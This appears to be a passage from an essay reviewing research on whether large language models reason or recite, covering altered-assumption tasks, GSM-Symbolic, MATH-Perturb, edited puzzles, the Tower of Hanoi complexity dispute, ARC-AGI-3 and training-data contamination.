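Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the usual assumptions behind 11 tasks while keeping the general method of solution the same. In one task, models added two-digit numbers in bases other than ten. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries when it reaches nine, so 45 + 36 is 82 instead of 81. To check that a model had understood the instruction, they also asked it an easier question under the same altered assumptions. For arithmetic, they asked which number follows a given one.

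The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent. For the additions, the prompt asked it to reason step by step.

| Base | Next number | Addition, no examples | Addition, 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 90.0 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 91.0 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 100 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 could usually count in base 9 but got most of the sums wrong. Worked examples in the prompt closed most of the gap between its base-10 and base-9 accuracy, so it could apply much of the general method once shown how. Wu and colleagues gave more weight to the remaining gap, because the gains were levelling off by 16 examples. Longer numbers widened the gap. On four-digit numbers with no examples, GPT-4 scored 83.4% in base 10 and 14.6% in base 9.

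Other tasks showed similar drops. GPT-4 correctly worked out the output of 73.5% of short Python programs, but only 24.8% when the prompt said that lists start at position 1 instead of 0. Its accuracy at judging whether four-move chess openings were legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the knights and bishops swapped starting squares. It always answered correctly when asked where the swapped pieces stood, so it had not simply missed the instruction.

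Wu and colleagues describe reasoning and reciting as two ends of a continuum, and do not conclude that the models only recite. Most scores on the altered tasks were above chance, and models that did better on the familiar version of a task usually did better on the altered one too. The idea of a continuum also fits the mixtures of rules and heuristics found in smaller networks.

They also acknowledge that the altered tasks may be harder. Base 11 has an extra digit to handle, and sums in base 9 tend to be longer. In another task, the model had to name a certain note of a well-known melody in an unusual key. A musician might recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step to the familiar task.

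### School problems with new numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made smaller changes. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in the blanks to make 50 new versions of each question. They also made versions with extra conditions and versions with an irrelevant clause. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the 25 models tested. The two o1 models are early reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering.

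| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that current language models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data. The results for new names and numbers weakly support this. GPT-4o's score barely changed, o1-mini's rose, and a score of 96% on 100 questions has a standard error of about two percentage points.

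*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated this part of the study with 20 of the open models. Fifty versions of one question tend to be similarly difficult, so they are not 50 independent tests. The paper therefore used a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. Performance changed significantly for only eight of the 20 models. The new versions also contained larger numbers on average, and accounting for this removed half of those eight cases.

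In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the differences they report would not be significant under the assumptions of an earlier critique. They add that extensive statistical testing matters little to their main point.

Adding an irrelevant clause to a question lowers accuracy by far too much to be noise, and Długosz and colleagues did not test this effect. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Eight worked examples of the same question without the extra clause did not generally restore the lost accuracy.

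In other questions, the wording may be partly responsible for the errors. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. At $9 a loaf and $3 a muffin, the intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. Readers normally expect an "if" clause to matter, so the question partly tests how a model interprets strange wording.

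### Seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues also applied their compression and distinction tests to large language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. Each statement in a puzzle gives a person's seat or relates two people's positions, and the state is the set of arrangements still possible.

For example, "A is in seat 1" and "C is in seat 3" leave only the order A, B, C, as do "A is in seat 1" and "A is two seats away from C". Any further statement is therefore possible after both pairs or after neither. A model fails the compression test if it accepts one of five further statements after one pair but rejects the same statement after the other.

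The table gives results for four of the eight models. "Puzzles solved" is accuracy when the statements determine everyone's seat.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

GPT-4 solved every logic puzzle but had one of the lower compression scores, the highest being Qwen's 0.53. Vafa and colleagues take this as evidence that a language model can do well at a logic task without a coherent world model.

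As with the taxi routes, the compression test magnifies small error rates. Each pair of prompts requires ten verdicts, two on each of five statements. If GPT-4 got each verdict wrong 16% of the time, independently of the others, the two verdicts on a statement would differ 27% of the time, and it would pass all five comparisons about 21% of the time, which is its actual score.

An error rate of 16% is still surprisingly high for a model that solves every complete puzzle. If errors were equally likely on every statement, this rate would give a distinction recall of about 0.71. The observed recall was only 0.56, so GPT-4 probably made more mistakes on the statements that separate two states. But the new question is also about what is possible given incomplete information, whereas the original puzzles have only one arrangement to find.

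### When the familiar solution no longer works

Changing only the numbers in a problem leaves the solution method unchanged, so a model could pass by recalling the method. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models stop using a method when it no longer works. They took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, and wrote two slightly edited versions of each, only one of which could still be solved by the original method. The table gives accuracy in percent.

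| Model | Original | Method still works | Method no longer works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |

The reasoning models lost almost nothing when the original method still worked on the altered problem, and about 14 to 16 points when it did not. However, the edits that made the method fail were also meant to require harder mathematics, so the drop reflects both the added difficulty and the models' habit of using the original method where it no longer works.

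The wrong answers help separate these causes. One original problem is to find the probability that three people picked from ten at a round table sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the edited version, the three are picked in order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. When three people sit in consecutive seats, the second one picked is in the middle a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in 10 of 20 attempts, and in about three of the ten failures it reduced the problem to the original one.

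Huang and colleagues examined 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed about 40% of them to memorisation. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

Their data also show that leaked items can inflate a model's score. MATH has a public training set and a separate test set. MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, solved 32.3% of the original problems from the training set but only 5.2% of those from the test set. On edited versions of the training problems that the same method could still solve, its score fell to 7.3%. The larger general models did not show this pattern, so leaks of this kind do not explain their results.

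Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, avoided the problem of added difficulty by making the altered versions easier. They edited 97 well-known puzzles so that each answer became obvious. In one original puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, which takes some work to prove. The easy version has 15 purple chameleons, so each can meet one of the 15 yellow ones and they all end up maroon.

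Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 93.8% of the original puzzles but only 62.9% of the easy ones. OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 solved 87.6% and 74.2%, respectively. The solutions often contained remnants of the original puzzle. On about a fifth of the easy puzzles, o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a wrong answer with a solution that closely followed the one for the original puzzle. Even when o1 correctly answered yes to the chameleon question, it used a flawed version of the argument from the original puzzle.

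A reader who knows a famous puzzle might reasonably take a small edit for a misprint and answer the original question. To help address this objection, the researchers also changed the setting of 64 of the easy puzzles but kept the logic. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the nine models.

| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version in a new setting |
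|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models scored 5 to 19 points higher in the new setting, so resemblance to the famous puzzle caused some of their errors. The test doesn't show whether a model missed the edit or treated it as a mistake, because the new setting removes both causes.

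The drop for o3 does not appear in this table. The scores here must come from different runs or different grading, because if o3 solved only 73% of these 64 puzzles, it could not have solved 87.6% of all 97 originals. Whether o3 does worse on the easy versions therefore depends on which set of scores one uses.

### The dispute over puzzle complexity

Another way to alter a puzzle is to keep the rules and add pieces. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) did this with four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

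Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that size the models also wrote shorter chains of thought, although most were well below their output limit. Supplying the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. The researchers concluded that these models fail to develop problem-solving abilities that generalise.

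Critics objected to the scoring. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the starting positions had no solution. Others argued that the largest puzzles needed answers longer than the models could write. At ten tokens a move, the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks would take about 330,000 tokens, five times the 64,000 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had for its reasoning and answer combined.

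But the output limit can't explain where the failures begin, because eight disks need 255 moves, or about 2,500 tokens by the same estimate. Shojaee and colleagues made this point in a revised version of their paper, which leaves out sizes above 12.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) raises a different objection, that a long solution is not necessarily difficult. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule. When the prompt asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, solved the 15-disk puzzle with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. Malek and colleagues mention that the comment began as a joke, but they consider some of its criticisms legitimate.

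The program shows that the models knew the rule, which they could have learned from the many textbooks that contain it. Applying it hundreds of times without a mistake is a separate ability. A model that made a mistake on 0.5% of moves would solve 86% of five-disk puzzles, 28% of eight-disk puzzles and fewer than 1% of ten-disk puzzles. A sharp collapse is therefore to be expected if small errors add up, as they do in the bound Liang and colleagues proved for chain-of-thought reasoning.

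A constant error rate does not explain all the results. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. It was also nearly perfect on the five-disk version, which takes 31 moves, yet failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, but they could not check this.

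Some of the decline also appears in tests without these flaws. Malek and colleagues asked o1 which of four sets of values makes a logical formula true. Every question had an answer, and o1 only had to pick an option. Its accuracy was 100% on formulas nested up to four levels deep, 73% at eight levels and 35% at 12, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Tests of newer models

Results from 2026 suggest that language models have lost much of their sensitivity to surface changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) starts from the same 100 questions as GSM-Symbolic. Distracting context made accuracy collapse only for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the stronger models mostly handled new formats and paraphrases. The study used different prompts from earlier studies, so comparing their scores directly would be misleading.

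Conflicts with familiar facts still cause errors in longer chains of reasoning. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) tests whether models follow a database after someone has changed the facts in it. GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on the true and altered databases when it had to look up a single cell. Its accuracy on the altered one was 10 points lower on harder questions and 19 points lower on the hardest. The study attributes this to models falling back on what they already know as the reasoning gets longer. The gap on long questions was smaller for stronger models but did not disappear.

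Open-ended hypothetical questions are difficult even for larger models. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked six models to trace the consequences of an imagined change to the world. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came first and second, and all six did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others, but none came close to a perfect score. The test had no matching questions about the real world, so the results do not measure how much the imagined change lowers accuracy.

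These three studies suggest that new names, numbers and phrasing no longer worsen strong models' performance much, but a premise that contradicts familiar facts can still do so when a task takes several steps. The best evidence for this remaining weakness comes from a small model, and all three studies predate the leading models of autumn 2026.

### Environments with no familiar version

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark contains no familiar tasks. It consists of small game-like environments without instructions, and the player must work out the rules and goal by trying actions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading AI models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*.

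By November the scores were very different. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified the perfect score, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

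An altered task states the change and leaves most of the familiar task in place. The main danger is that the model follows a habit from the familiar version, as with the chameleons. In an unfamiliar environment, the model has no usual answer to fall back on, but it isn't told the rules either. It has to choose informative actions, infer the rules from the results, and then use them to plan. A model could be good at this and still answer the famous version of an edited puzzle, or it could solve edited puzzles and do badly in unfamiliar environments.

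Lepori and colleagues reported at the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics that language models can form an internal representation of new information in a prompt without then using it for the task. Park's network had a related problem with the invented cities of Atlantis, although there the new facts came from fine-tuning rather than the prompt.

The ARC-AGI-3 results show that some language-model systems can learn the rules of a new environment. They do not show why the results differed between March and November. Developers may have trained later models on similar interactive games, which would have made the environments more familiar than they were at launch. Astra's 30-point gain from a change of setup also shows that the score depends on the whole system, including the software that presents the environment and manages the model's memory, and not just on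 the trained network.

### What the models were trained on

These results are only indirect evidence about pure next-token predictors. Developers of current systems follow next-token training with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates whole answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. During this stage the model continues its own text, including its mistakes, so it can learn to detect and correct them. Success or failure on an altered task may therefore result from this later training.

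A model that reasons at length before answering can split an unfamiliar problem into familiar steps, so a correct final answer does not imply that the network could have predicted that answer directly. Shojaee and colleagues compared versions of two models with and without this kind of reasoning, using equal amounts of compute. The versions without it did as well or better on easy puzzles, the versions with it did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both failed on the hardest. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the extra text from the effect of the training that taught the models to write it.

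Almost nobody outside the companies that build these models knows what the training data contain, and this is the hardest gap to close. With GPT-4, unlike with the five-position walker, we can only guess what is out of distribution. We might guess, for instance, that base 9 is rarer than base 10. Wu and colleagues had no information about the training data of the four models they tested, and they did not assume that their altered tasks were absent from it. Textbooks explain base 9, and the chess variant with shuffled pieces has its own literature. If a model was trained on an altered task, its score on that task overstates how well it generalises.

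Results on altered tasks become harder to interpret once the tasks are public, because later models may have trained on them. Wu and colleagues published their code, test items and model responses in 2023, and the GSM-Symbolic questions have been public since 2024. If a newer model does well on the same 100 questions that an older one struggled with, its score alone does not show whether it has a more general method or has seen many more variants of those questions.

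Researchers can avoid part of the problem by controlling what a model learns, as Berglund and colleagues did with invented celebrities and Zhao and colleagues did by training small models from scratch. Neither method reproduces the scale and variety of a large model's training, which may be what allows such models to generalise. To test that directly, researchers would need a large model whose complete training data they could search.
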